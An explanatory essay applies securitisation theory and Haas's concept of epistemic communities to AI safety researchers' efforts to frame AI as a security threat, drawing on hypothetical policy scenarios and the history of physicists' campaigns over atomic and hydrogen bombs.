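# Can experts make governments treat a technology as a security threat? AI safety researchers and the framing of AI risk

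## What do "securitisation" and "epistemic community" mean?

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for what counts as knowledge, and a policy aim. Both terms belong to international relations, the study of how states deal with one another, and scholars gave them their present meanings separately in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Together, they raise the question of whether experts who believe that a technology endangers a nation, or everyone, can get governments to treat it as such a threat. Physicists tried to do this with nuclear weapons after 1945. Some AI safety researchers are now trying to do the same with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their field studies how to prevent severe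 harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it.

### The elements of securitisation

"Securitisation" was first a banking term. The political scientist Ole Wæver brought it into international relations in 1989, as Balzacq (2011) recounts in *Securitization Theory*. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) gave the idea its fullest statement in *Security*, and their approach became known as the Copenhagen School. They argued that security is a particular type of politics and can apply to the environment or the economy as well as to armies, while traditionalists at the time wanted to limit security studies to military and political matters.

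In an invented example, a health minister asks parliament for the power to close the borders against an epidemic. In their scheme, the minister is the securitising actor, the person or body that presents an issue as a threat. The population is the referent object, whatever the speaker says is in danger. The epidemic is the existential threat, a danger to survival. Parliament is the audience, whose acceptance the minister needs. Closing the borders is the exceptional measure, a step that the normal rules of politics would forbid or delay. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists the same components and adds a sense of urgency, which the speaker creates by claiming that there is no time for the usual procedure.

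At this point the minister has made only a securitising move. It becomes securitisation if parliament accepts it. If parliament refuses and asks for an ordinary budget request instead, the move has failed, however alarming the speech was. In a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, quoted in Stritzel (2007), securitisation succeeds when a political community comes to treat something as an existential threat to a thing it values, and this enables a call for urgent and exceptional measures. Under this definition, a community can accept the threat and hear the call but still do very little, so evidence that it accepted the threat does not show that it acted.

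Acceptance also does not settle whether the danger is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that a successful securitisation means only that the portrayal was persuasive. A scholar can believe that an epidemic is deadly and still ask why parliament closed the borders for this disease but left a worse one to the hospitals. Balzacq argues that if threats simply exist, leaders answer only for failing to stop them, but if people help make something a threat, those who define it can also be held to account for the definition and the measures it legitimates. This applies to scientists who issue warnings as well as to ministers who repeat them.

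### Words, audiences and practices

The Copenhagen School built its theory on the work of J. L. Austin, who observed that some utterances do things instead of describing them. Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it. Wæver thought that "security" works similarly, and that an official who says the word moves an issue into a different kind of politics.

Balzacq agrees that threats are created through politics, but he denies that words are the main cause. A bet or a marriage takes effect when the parties follow the set procedure, whatever the setting, but persuading a government depends on the circumstances, on what the audience already believes and fears, and on how much power the speaker and listener each have. Speakers use metaphors and stereotypes, and sometimes silence or lies. Balzacq quotes the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who credited words with an "almost magical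 power", and complains that many commentators drop the "almost". Bourdieu thought this power came from people's belief that the words and those who utter them are legitimate. A warning that a machine may escape control will carry a different weight coming from a prizewinning scientist than from a novelist or a company that sells the machine.

Balzacq wants the researcher to find out who the audience was in each case, whereas the speech-act version takes the audience as given and treats it as passive. For a technology, the audience could include ministers, legislators, security agencies and the public. These groups may disagree. For example, a legislature may be convinced while the agency that would have to act is not.

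Balzacq's objection goes furthest when he argues that many security problems develop with little or no speech. If customs officers start holding back shipments of a component and an intelligence agency opens a desk to track it, these officials are treating the component as a threat before any minister has called it one, perhaps without anyone having planned to. Balzacq's shorter definition of securitisation is therefore a set of connected practices that create threats, and the ways people produce, spread and receive those practices. His longer definition adds the referent object's critical vulnerability and a tailor-made policy that must start immediately.

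The objection is hard to dismiss, but accepting it makes the concept less precise. With the speech-act version, a researcher can point to a speech and a vote. Once feelings, tools and habits all count, two researchers can look at the same ministry and disagree about whether anything has been securitised, or when. The speech-act version is also vague in places, and Stritzel finds internal tensions in the Copenhagen School's account of what helps a move to succeed. Balzacq concedes that the two versions are ideal types and that most studies mix them. In practice, mixing them means recording what the experts said, then establishing who accepted it and what officials began to do differently. A speech that changes nobody's conduct is weak evidence of securitisation. If officials change their conduct without any expert having asked for it, that may be good evidence of securitisation, but it is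 no evidence of expert influence.

### Threats to humanity, and risks without an enemy

For most of its early history, the theory dealt with states and similar groups that cast one another as threats. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, explained this focus by noting that such groups easily construct each other as enemies. A speaker who wants to protect the whole international system has more trouble finding an audience, since humanity has no parliament. They nevertheless saw that the theory had missed some politics above the level of the single state, and they named this macrosecuritisation. Its referent object is larger than a state, and one overarching threat organises many smaller securitisations. In the Cold War, for example, each bloc claimed to defend a way of life, and governments on both sides interpreted local wars and coups as part of a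 single struggle between the blocs.

With nuclear weapons and AI, the referent object of macrosecuritisation is usually humanity as a whole. In national securitisation, the referent object is one nation and the threat is usually a named rival. The two can coexist, and a macrosecuritisation may even incorporate national ones. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, citing Buzan and Wæver, point out that they often conflict, because competition between states can undermine the coordination that a common danger requires. The political scientist Nathan Sears later based a theory of great-power failure on this conflict.

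*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) uses climate change to distinguish the two concepts in its title. Securitisation concerns a threat, a direct cause of harm such as a hostile army, while riskification concerns the conditions that make harm possible. A government that riskifies an issue treats it as a lasting risk to be managed by precaution and regulation, rather than looking for an enemy to defeat by emergency measures. Corry thought that earlier writers on risk had conflated the two when they suggested that risk was becoming the new form of security, with exceptional measures becoming permanent and extending to hypothetical dangers.

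Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish the language of threat, the language of risk and ordinary politics in a grid, which they adapted from earlier work and applied to twenty-five American texts on AI. In the language of threat, the task is to defend the referent object (the thing to be protected) against something outside it, and its survival justifies secrecy and unconstrained action. In the language of risk, the task is to govern the object better and make it more resilient, which justifies precautions and safety margins. In ordinary politics, the object competes with other goods, so people may legitimately trade some safety for some growth.

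Scholars disagree about whether risk management counts as securitisation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat it as one variety, which they call "risk-based securitization", while Corry treats it as something separate. If experts warn of a catastrophe and a government responds with inspections and compulsory insurance, the experts have securitised the issue by the broader usage. By Corry's, they have influenced policy without securitising the issue. His narrower usage is more useful for judging expert influence because it separates two outcomes that experts may value very differently, since many would be content with the inspections but alarmed by the secrecy that securitisation can bring.

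### What makes experts an epistemic community

Securitisation theory leaves open where a minister's belief about a danger comes from, and for a technical danger the source is often a body of specialists. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, supplied the standard definition of such a body. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a particular domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. They may come from several disciplines, but they have four things in common:

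- values, or "principled beliefs", which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, from which they work out which policies would lead to which results;
- notions of validity, meaning criteria, set within the group, for weighing and testing knowledge;
- a policy enterprise, a set of practices directed at a set of problems in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

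One case in the special issue was about the role of cetologists, the scientists who study whales, in the international management of whaling. In Haas's terms, roughly, such scientists might believe that whale stocks are worth preserving, that catches above a certain level shrink a stock, that population counts of a certain quality can show this, and that governments should set catch limits accordingly.

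The same case helps distinguish an epistemic community from similar groups. Haas classified groups involved in policy by whether their members share values and whether they share beliefs about causes.

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes |
| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No |
| Discipline or profession | No | Yes |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No |

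The managers of the whaling industry formed an interest group, united by what they stood to gain. The environmentalists who lobbied against them shared a cause, as members of a social movement do, but they could campaign without agreeing on a model of whale populations. Haas proposed that if anomalies undermined the causal beliefs of an epistemic community, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. This test is clear enough in principle but awkward to use in research, because experts seldom face evidence so decisive that everyone can see whether they ought to have withdrawn.

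Members of a profession may share methods and a settled stock of knowledge, but they differ from an epistemic community because their common ethics come from a professional code and commit them to no particular policy. In Haas's example, Keynesians could be an epistemic community within the economics profession, because they apply a shared view of the economy to a shared programme. Government agencies also differ from epistemic communities, because they work largely to preserve their missions and budgets. Experts who take posts inside an agency and use its leverage still belong to the epistemic community as long as their shared beliefs guide what they do there.

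Haas's definition allows members of an epistemic community to argue intensely with each other and to refine their views as new information comes in. He did not limit the concept to natural scientists, although Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, often in single case studies. Haas described what experts give officials as interpretation rather than guesswork or raw data. He doubted that outsiders could always identify or evaluate the tests a community uses to validate its claims, so officials who take its advice are taking part of it on trust.

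The definition of an epistemic community does not require its members to talk about survival. They may make a securitising move themselves, give a finding to a minister who makes one, or ask for risk management and resist describing the issue as a threat.

### One finding, four kinds of politics

Suppose a laboratory tests a new AI model and finds that it can help an unskilled person write malware (software that damages computers or steals from their owners). The finding does not determine how a government will respond.

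In ordinary politics, a legislative committee might handle the issue. The referent objects are everyday computer users and firms that lose money to fraud, and nobody claims that their survival is at stake. Legislators weigh those losses against the time that honest programmers save with the same model. They might raise the penalties for computer crime or make developers liable for some of the damage. Lobbyists argue over the details, and the resulting law is a compromise.

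A regulator who treats the finding as a risk would start instead with the conditions that let malware do harm, such as hospital computers that nobody has updated or powerful models that anyone can use without checks. The referent object here is the country's computer networks, which the regulator wants to keep working. The regulator could require tests before a model's release, phase in access to its most dangerous abilities, make companies report incidents, and insist on backups. These rules have no natural end date, because no victory would make them unnecessary.

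If the same laboratory report goes before a national security council, alongside intelligence that a rival state's hackers are using such models, the referent object becomes the nation. Officials may classify the test results, restrict exports of the model and the chips that run it, and move the testing into an intelligence agency. They may also decide that the country needs better malware of its own, and treat the finding that alarmed the laboratory's researchers as a reason to develop the ability further.

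A speaker who presents the finding as a threat to humanity has to claim much more, for instance that AI systems with this skill could spread through the world's networks beyond anyone's control. The referent object is then everyone, rather than a single state. The measures that fit this claim are joint limits on what developers may build or release, cross-border inspections, and a duty to warn other governments, including rivals. Each measure restricts states' freedom of action to some degree, and none can take full effect until several governments accept the claim.

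A government cannot simply combine these responses, because they conflict over who should see the laboratory's report. The risk regulator wants hospitals to see it so that they can protect themselves, the security council wants it kept secret, and a government that believed humanity was in danger would send it to the rival. Some measures, however, fit more than one kind of politics. Testing before release could serve a regulator's safety margin, a military advantage or an international agreement. An order to test models is therefore poor evidence of how a government understands the danger. Better evidence comes from which agency runs the tests, who receives the results, and what officials do with a model that fails.

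## How could experts make a technology a security matter?

Experts who discover a danger usually cannot take exceptional measures against it themselves, such as closing an airspace or classifying a field of research, so they have to persuade officials who can. Haas described this process in terms of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. He was explaining how governments come to coordinate their policies on matters as different as food aid and nuclear arms, but the same process could lead a government to treat a technology as a threat.

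Suppose a cheap transmitter comes on the market that can feed false positions to an airliner's navigation system. A group of radio engineers has worried about this for years and wants the government to act.

### From an uncertain minister to a permanent office

The process begins with a transport minister who does not understand the problem she faces. Haas, following the political scientist Alexander George, counts decision-makers as uncertain if they lack either adequate information about the situation or the general knowledge to judge where different courses of action would lead. The minister lacks both. She does not know how many transmitters people have bought, and even if she did, she could not judge whether to expect delays or crashes. She may not realise how little she understands. Haas thought that officials often abandon their habits and turn to experts only after a crisis or shock.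 Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves, when a finding reaches the news and alarms both voters and ministers.

She asks the engineers for an explanation. They tell her that the weakness lies in the receivers, which accept any signal in the right format, and that if the police seize these transmitters, others will soon replace them. An intelligence officer might explain the same incidents by who is buying the transmitters. The engineers' explanation leads to a policy of replacing the receivers, while the officer's leads to pursuing a hostile buyer. By tracing causes and effects, experts may also lead officials to redefine the state's interests. A minister who saw navigation as a convenience for passengers might come to see it as something that ports, hospitals and the armed forces depend on.

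If the minister adopts the engineers' account of cause and effect, some options drop out before anyone votes on them. Once she believes that the receivers are the problem, a ban on transmitters no longer looks like a solution, so nobody has to argue against it. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Officials also tend to stop searching once they find a good enough option, so whoever draws up the list has much influence over what they choose.

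The minister then needs people to carry out the policy, and she appoints some of the engineers. In the cases that Haas introduced, experts influenced governments by sitting on advisory and regulatory bodies, where they could draft background papers and brief diplomats. In the last step, the experts' view of the problem becomes part of an institution's routine, which can last a long time. Haas mentions a Norwegian ministry that took its safety regulations for oil tankers and applied them to offshore oil rigs in the 1970s. An office that radio engineers set up may likewise keep treating false signals as an engineering problem long after the engineers have retired.

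Haas drew on two schools of thought about why political leaders defer to experts. Organisation theorists expect leaders under uncertainty to look for information and defer to whoever can give credible technical advice. Scholars of politics expect leaders to defer only to advice that helps them do what they already wanted to do. Haas allowed for both. A leader in a crisis may not know which policy would serve her political interests, and experts she calls in for political cover may move the policy towards goals she never had in mind. She can also use the experts to delay, citing statistics to justify waiting, and can point to their advice if the policy later fails. An invitation to brief a minister is therefore weak evidence that the experts have influenced her.

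### Requesting, endorsing and objecting

The Copenhagen School's 1998 framework had a category for people like the engineers, "functional actors", who significantly influence security decisions without being the referent object or the actor who calls for its protection. In *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, Floyd (2021) found that scholars had hardly developed the category since. Buzan told Floyd that he and his co-authors had pulled the term "out of the air".

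Floyd defines functional actors more exactly by grouping the people around a securitisation according to when they act. A securitisation requester tries to get someone more powerful to start one. A pre-emptor tries to stop one before it starts. Functional actors endorse or oppose a securitisation that is already under way. They act on behalf of others, since they are neither under threat nor accused of threatening anyone. Floyd lists "epistemic community" as one of five roles they can play. The others are rebels, champions, gatekeepers such as the news media, and those who lend or deny legitimacy, such as parliaments.

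In these terms, engineers who urge the minister to take emergency powers over the airspace are requesters. They become functional actors if they later testify that her emergency powers are justified, or that closing airports will not fix faulty receivers. The distinction matters because a community can be good at one task and poor at the other. It also draws attention to experts who use their standing to resist securitisation. Floyd notes that environmentalists in richer countries, including academics, have long opposed giving the military charge of environmental security, but that many of them want governments in poorer countries to treat environmental harm as a security matter, provided the aim is to keep people safe.

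An expert's objection has no formal force, and Floyd thinks the same is true of objections from the people a measure is meant to protect. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014 and 2015, many people in the affected areas rejected the emergency measures, and some attacked workers carrying out safe burials, but the measures continued. Floyd concludes that securitisation does not strictly need its audience's consent, contrary to the usual definition. Part of the disagreement is about who counts as the audience. Floyd includes only those whom the speaker promises to protect or warns off, while other scholars include parliaments and technical bodies. On either view, the engineers need the minister's support, but it is less clear whether they also need the passengers' support.

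The engineers also face the difficulty that few people care about receivers. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) met the same problem in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, which treats cyber security as a separate sector with its own threats and referent objects. They argue that the security of networks and individuals matters politically because of its connection to collective referent objects: the state, society, the nation and the economy. An expert who wants exceptional measures for a network therefore has to show what else would fail if the network did. This may take the expert well outside their own field. A radio engineer, for example, can say with authority that a receiver will accept a false signal, but not whether a week without flights would endanger the nation.

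Hansen and Nissenbaum also describe "technification", in which speakers present an issue as one that only technical expertise can resolve. This raises the standing of experts and gives them a large say in what counts as a threat, because hardly anyone else can check their claims. It can also make a political choice look like a technical one. How much a country should spend on new receivers depends on what else the money could buy, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. Haas acknowledged critics' similar fear that handing decisions to specialists would further limit the public's access to power.

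### Why some communities succeed and others fail

Experts can easily lose authority that rests on other people's inability to check their claims, since one equally qualified opponent may be enough to make a minister hesitate. Cross therefore hypothesizes that a more cohesive expert community will have more influence. She proposes four measures of cohesion: how competitively members are selected and how thoroughly they are trained, how often and how well they meet, how far they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. Each is a matter of degree, and a community can be strong without scoring highly on all four.

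Her examples come mostly from European diplomacy. When senior military officials in the European Union (EU) receive firm instructions that would break an existing consensus, they often skip the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out. In an older example, scientists disagreed for much of the nineteenth century about whether a microbe or foul air caused cholera. When they reached a consensus in the late 1890s, governments could enact international sanitary guidelines for the first time.

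Cohesion may matter less than these examples suggest. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American community of arms-control experts with a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control, but describes it as several factions with common ground against intellectual and policy rivals. Experts may only need to agree on what to oppose and on a few policy measures. A scholar who already knows that a community succeeded can also easily describe its members as united, which risks making the argument circular. Cross's four measures help with this problem only if researchers also apply them to failed communities.

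Experts also need access to decision-makers, however united they are. Cross's survey of earlier research lists access to all the necessary top decision-makers among the conditions for success, and critics complain that the literature too often takes this access for granted. Cross replies that many expert communities sit inside government, where access is easy. The structure of government also affects experts' influence. Cross cites Anthony Zito's study of acid rain policy in the EU, whose institutions offered experts many ways in but also gave opponents many chances to block proposals. Zito concluded that experts there do best early, before the costs of change are known. That would favour experts on new technologies, whose costs and benefits are hardest to estimate at the start.

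Officials must also want the advice. Without a crisis, organisations seldom reconsider their past choices, so even experts with sound evidence and access to officials may be ignored. Haas notes that states have often reacted differently to the same expert consensus, citing comparative studies of how Britain, Canada and the United States assessed particular pesticides. He expected experts to have more effect when officials are regulating something for the first time and hold no strong views about it. Cross accepts that a crisis makes officials more likely to consult experts, but doubts that it makes the experts more likely to prevail. To be heard in a crisis, experts may need to have convinced officials beforehand that they are worth listening to.

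Experts who persuade a government to treat a technology as a security threat may then lose influence over the issue. Haas reports earlier studies which found that cooperation between officials of different countries weakened as an issue became more prominent and turned into "high politics", the business of heads of government. John Ikenberry, a contributor to Haas's special issue, found that experts could agree on the post-war economy only in areas away from the political turmoil. Ronald Krebs, a critic whom Cross quotes, thinks that leaders consult experts on technical details and rarely on the basic questions of international relations. If these scholars are right, engineers who convince a government that false signals threaten the nation's survival may lose the issue to generals. Cross expects governments to consult national security experts more when threats suddenly increase. Both expectations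 could be right, because the specialists a government consults after it accepts a threat may not be the ones who warned of it.

### Four levels of influence

Scholars who call experts "influential" can mean anything from getting a newspaper headline to controlling a government department. Securitisation research has no agreed way to distinguish these levels of influence. Its many case studies follow no standardised method, as E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* notes. Experts' influence can be sorted into four levels, though none of these scholars proposes the scale in this form.

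| Level | In the navigation case | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts win attention | The minister discusses false signals in cabinet | Agendas, speeches and hearings that take up the warning |
| Experts set the frame | Officials describe the problem as weak receivers | Official papers that adopt the experts' causes and referent object in place of earlier ones |
| Experts obtain measures | A law requires new receivers | Rules, budgets or powers that match the experts' proposals and bind someone |
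| Experts keep control of what the measures are used for | The new office goes on fixing receivers and does not start building transmitters | Later decisions on staff, secrecy and targets, especially where the experts' aims conflict with the government's |

The levels often come in this order, but a community can reach one without reaching the one before it. The engineers might get their law because the minister wants to punish a foreign manufacturer. They would then have obtained a measure, but someone else would have set the frame. A community can also shape how governments see an issue and then lose its influence. Cross recounts how experts persuaded governments to bring services into negotiations on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, although governments had not previously spoken of services as trade. Once the governments were convinced, the experts' influence declined.

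Framing is the easiest level to misjudge, because officials can pick up experts' phrases without the reasoning behind them, or use similar words for reasons of their own. In the American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied, scientific and technical organisations tended to present AI as a danger to humanity as a whole, whereas the language of government departments and agencies varied with their mandates. An agency whose job is to counter adversaries may describe a new technology in terms of adversaries whatever experts have told it. Shared vocabulary is therefore better evidence of experts' influence if an official has given up an older way of talking or adopted a description that does not suit the agency.

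Control is the hardest level to establish, and the evidence for it comes last. An office whose founding report the engineers signed may spend years doing what they hoped before a new minister asks it to jam a rival's aircraft. Their influence then depends on whether they can refuse, or at least make their refusal hard to overrule.

### Testing a claim of influence against its rivals

Haas called the methods for showing expert influence straightforward but painstaking. A researcher first establishes who belongs to the expert community and what they believe, using their early publications, testimony and speeches. The researcher then traces the members' activities and their effect on officials at various times, looks for credible alternatives that the community's influence ruled out, and considers other explanations for what officials did. Haas also wanted researchers to compare places where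 the community was active with places where it was not, and to compare the periods before, during and after its activity. When a technology becomes a security matter, four other explanations deserve serious consideration.

**Governments picked experts who suited them.** In this explanation, the minister had already decided to replace the receivers and looked for engineers who would agree. This is a realistic worry even in well-known cases. Cross notes that the American government initially selected the arms-control experts whom Adler studied, and Adler writes of a "political selection" of ideas. If ministry papers survive from before the appointments and already contain the policy, the engineers added little beyond their reputation. A list of candidates whom officials passed over would also help, especially if it includes people with similar qualifications and different opinions. If the minister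 chose the engineers for their convenient views and then refused their advice when it became inconvenient, that would be telling evidence against their influence. The best evidence for it would be a minister who dropped a stated preference after hearing them. But even where selection is plain, somebody had to develop the idea before a government could select it, so the experts may have supplied the frame without the power to make anyone adopt it.

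**An event caused the change.** Suppose an airliner crashes after following a false signal, and parliament passes the receiver law a month later. The engineers had been warning for ten years without result, so the timing suggests that the crash prompted the law. The engineers may still have influenced what the law says. A crash shows that something is wrong but not which receivers to replace or by what date. If the law repeats a detail from an old engineering paper that lawmakers would hardly have invented, the engineers shaped the response. The best comparison would include a country that had a similar crash but no organised engineers, and one that had the engineers but no crash. If the first passed the same law and the second passed nothing, the event looks decisive. Such comparisons are rarely conclusive, because governments copy one another. Haas argued that experts' ideas spread from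 state to state, so the country without engineers may have borrowed its law from a country that had them.

**Industry wanted the policy.** Manufacturers of secure receivers would profit from the law, and Floyd warns that lobbying can lead defence experts to pass off vested interests as objective knowledge. When companies and experts ask for the same thing, it is hard to tell which of them influenced the government. Researchers learn more from rules on which the two disagree, such as one that forces manufacturers to recall old receivers at their own expense. If the government adopts the rules that both sides want and drops every rule that only the engineers want, industry is the better explanation. Lobbying records, draft amendments and the sources of the experts' funding can show who asked for what. Researchers also need the dates, because a company that endorses a rule only once its passage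 is certain did not cause it. Working for a company does not prove that an expert speaks for it. Haas describes atmospheric scientists employed by companies who kept to their scientific beliefs about the ozone layer, against their companies' immediate economic needs.

**Rivalry between states** may have led the government to act, because a hostile power was testing its own transmitters. If so, official activity should rise after the rival's tests and purchases, and should depend little on when the engineers published. Internal assessments should name the rival and focus on its capabilities. How the government handles the repair is even stronger evidence. Engineers who worry about all air travel would share it even with the rival, while a government moved mainly by rivalry would keep it secret. A useful comparison is a danger of equal size in which no rival has an interest. If the same government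 ignores that danger despite equally good advice, then advice was probably not what moved it the first time.

All four tests require care with documents, because the people who write them have reasons to exaggerate the experts' role. Experts like to think they mattered, and ministers like to say they had scientific grounds for their decisions. A draft or private letter written before the outcome was known is better evidence than a later memoir or interview, and an official's complaint about the engineers' interference may be better evidence than a speech thanking them.

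Several of these causes can operate together, so a researcher should ask separately why a government acted at all and why it chose the response it did. If the minister would have declared an emergency after the crash even without the engineers, they did not cause the emergency. They still determined the response if, without them, she would have hunted for transmitters and left the receivers unchanged.

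## What did scientists achieve with nuclear weapons?

Physicists asked the American government for two different things. In 1939 a few of them urged it to look into atomic bombs because Germany might build one. This was a move towards national securitisation, and it led to far more than they had requested. From 1945 a larger group, including some of the same people, wanted governments to treat the bomb as a danger to everyone and put it under international control. This macrosecuritising move had failed by the end of 1946. Expertise alone can hardly explain the difference in outcome, since the technology, the government and many of the experts were the same.

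### Asking for a bomb, then for restraint

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, feared that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes others to split. With help from two other Hungarian émigrés, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned of extremely powerful bombs and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. It asked only for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, a supply of ore, and help raising money for experiments.

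Roosevelt responded to Einstein's letter by setting up a committee, which provided only $6,000 for materials. The letter had also framed the science as a race with Germany, though officials who already feared Germany needed little persuading. The government did not commit itself until a British committee of physicists calculated in 1941 that a bomb with about 25 pounds of the right kind of uranium would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. That estimate arguably did more than Einstein's letter to bring about the Manhattan Project, the army's programme to build the bomb, which began in 1942.

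The physicists lost control of the work they had asked for. The army refused Einstein clearance, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, tried to have Szilard interned. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was far from having a bomb. This removed the letter's reason for urgency, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat resigned for that reason, but almost no one else did.

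In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report predicted that other countries would soon have bombs, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent an arms race. It proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries. Franck carried it to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Within days, four physicists with much better access told Stimson's advisers that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that was building the bomb. The four added that scientists had no special competence in political or military questions.

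The Franck Report barely got the government's attention. Franck and his colleagues had no seat on the bodies that advised Stimson, and officials who wanted to use the bomb could cite more eminent physicists who saw no alternative.

### The attempt at international control

After Hiroshima the scientists had no trouble getting a hearing. They founded a federation and a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given military officers a large part in running atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission instead, so on this point they got the measure they wanted, though the commission went on to make thousands of bombs. The Act also kept most knowledge about the weapons strictly secret, even from Britain, whose scientists had helped build them.

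Oppenheimer had his greatest influence early in 1946, as the only nuclear physicist among five consultants whom the State Department asked for a plan of international control. Their report, named after the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, came out in March. It argued from the physics that a country that mines uranium and runs reactors for electricity has already done much of the work of making a bomb. Inspectors would therefore find it nearly impossible to detect forbidden activities inside permitted plants, and every government would suspect the others. The consultants proposed an international authority that would own the mines and run all the dangerous plants, leaving only the harmless ones to individual countries. If a government seized a plant on its territory, the others would know well before it had a weapon.

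For a few weeks, official American thinking followed the atomic scientists' framing. A government paper accepted their account of the causes, treated the whole world as what needed protecting, and recommended their remedy. President Truman then gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could veto it. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Baruch told the United Nations on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan under which the Americans would destroy their bombs first. In July the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. Ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic commission backed the Baruch Plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained,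 and a plan for world control would achieve little without Soviet consent.

Baruch's changes made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, but they probably did not cause the refusal. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and there is little sign that he ever considered giving it up. Soviet diplomats objected that the plan would open their mines and factories to foreigners while only the Americans had the bomb. The objection was self-serving, but it resembles the warning in Hobson and Corry (2023), *Existential security*, that a claim to secure humanity can legitimise the interests of a dominant power. An appeal on behalf of humanity was understandably unconvincing when it came from the only government that had the weapon.

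### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American physicists and officials responded by calling for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice, and all eight members at the October meeting opposed the crash programme. They noted that nobody had a workable design and that the effort would draw resources away from ordinary atomic bombs, which they wanted the country to improve. They also objected on moral grounds. Six members thought that the weapon might become an instrument of genocide and that the United States should never make it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil in any light and suggested inviting other nations to renounce it as well.

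Few expert bodies have had better access to government than this committee, or agreed so completely, but Truman overruled it in January 1950. According to later accounts, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, was told they could, and ended the meeting within minutes.

Teller, who had helped with the 1939 letter, had been pressing for a hydrogen bomb since 1942. He told senators, air force officers and members of the Commission that national survival depended on it. He got his programme and, in 1952, a second weapons laboratory. His argument fitted what the military, leading members of Congress and the president already believed about the Soviet Union. Superior knowledge does not explain his success, because the design he was promoting in 1949 turned out not to work, and he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one only in 1951. The physicist Ernest Lawrence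 and the commissioner Lewis Strauss were also arguing for the bomb, so the government would probably have heard the case without him. To a large extent, then, the government selected the expert who suited it. Teller still contributed more than his reputation, because he had kept the idea alive for years when few others were working on it.

Oppenheimer dropped his opposition once he saw the 1951 design, which he called "technically sweet". That makes it harder to tell how much the 1949 advice had rested on morality and how much on doubts about the engineering. The Commission still suspended his security clearance in late 1953, after a former congressional aide accused him of being a Soviet agent. At a hearing in spring 1954, Teller testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands. The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance,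 partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The Commission agreed by four to one, citing his character and associations rather than his opinions. In 2022 the American energy secretary vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

On the four levels, Oppenheimer had gone from drafting official policy to having no official audience at all. An adviser without clearance cannot read the papers on which officials want advice. The decision to treat atomic knowledge as a matter of national security had brought secrecy, which allowed officials to remove an expert without answering his arguments.

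### Strategists and climate modellers

Another group of experts did better from the late 1950s. They were strategists, economists and physicists at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the air force. Most of them set aside abolishing nuclear weapons and asked how two hostile states could both have them without stumbling into war. They concluded that neither side should be able to gain by striking first. This meant that a shield against missiles could be dangerous, because a country that trusted its shield might be tempted to attack, and its rival would build more missiles to get through.

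Emanuel Adler's 1992 study traces how this reasoning spread from academic seminars to the American government, then to Soviet scientists and officials, and finally into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited both powers' missile defences. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, presented the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin protested that defences save lives, but his government signed the treaty five years later. This reversal is good evidence of influence, but not conclusive, because missile defences were also expensive and unreliable, and the Soviet leadership had reason to fear that American ones would improve faster.

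The strategists set a frame and obtained a measure, but the United States left the treaty in 2002, and the number of warheads grew for years after 1972. They also made no macrosecuritising move, because they showed each government that restraint served its own security. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that efforts to protect humanity will succeed only if states come to see them as part of their national interest, and the treaty supports this claim. But he would not accept the strategists' bargain, because he sees deterrence itself as the danger, since it makes humanity's survival depend on deterrence never failing.

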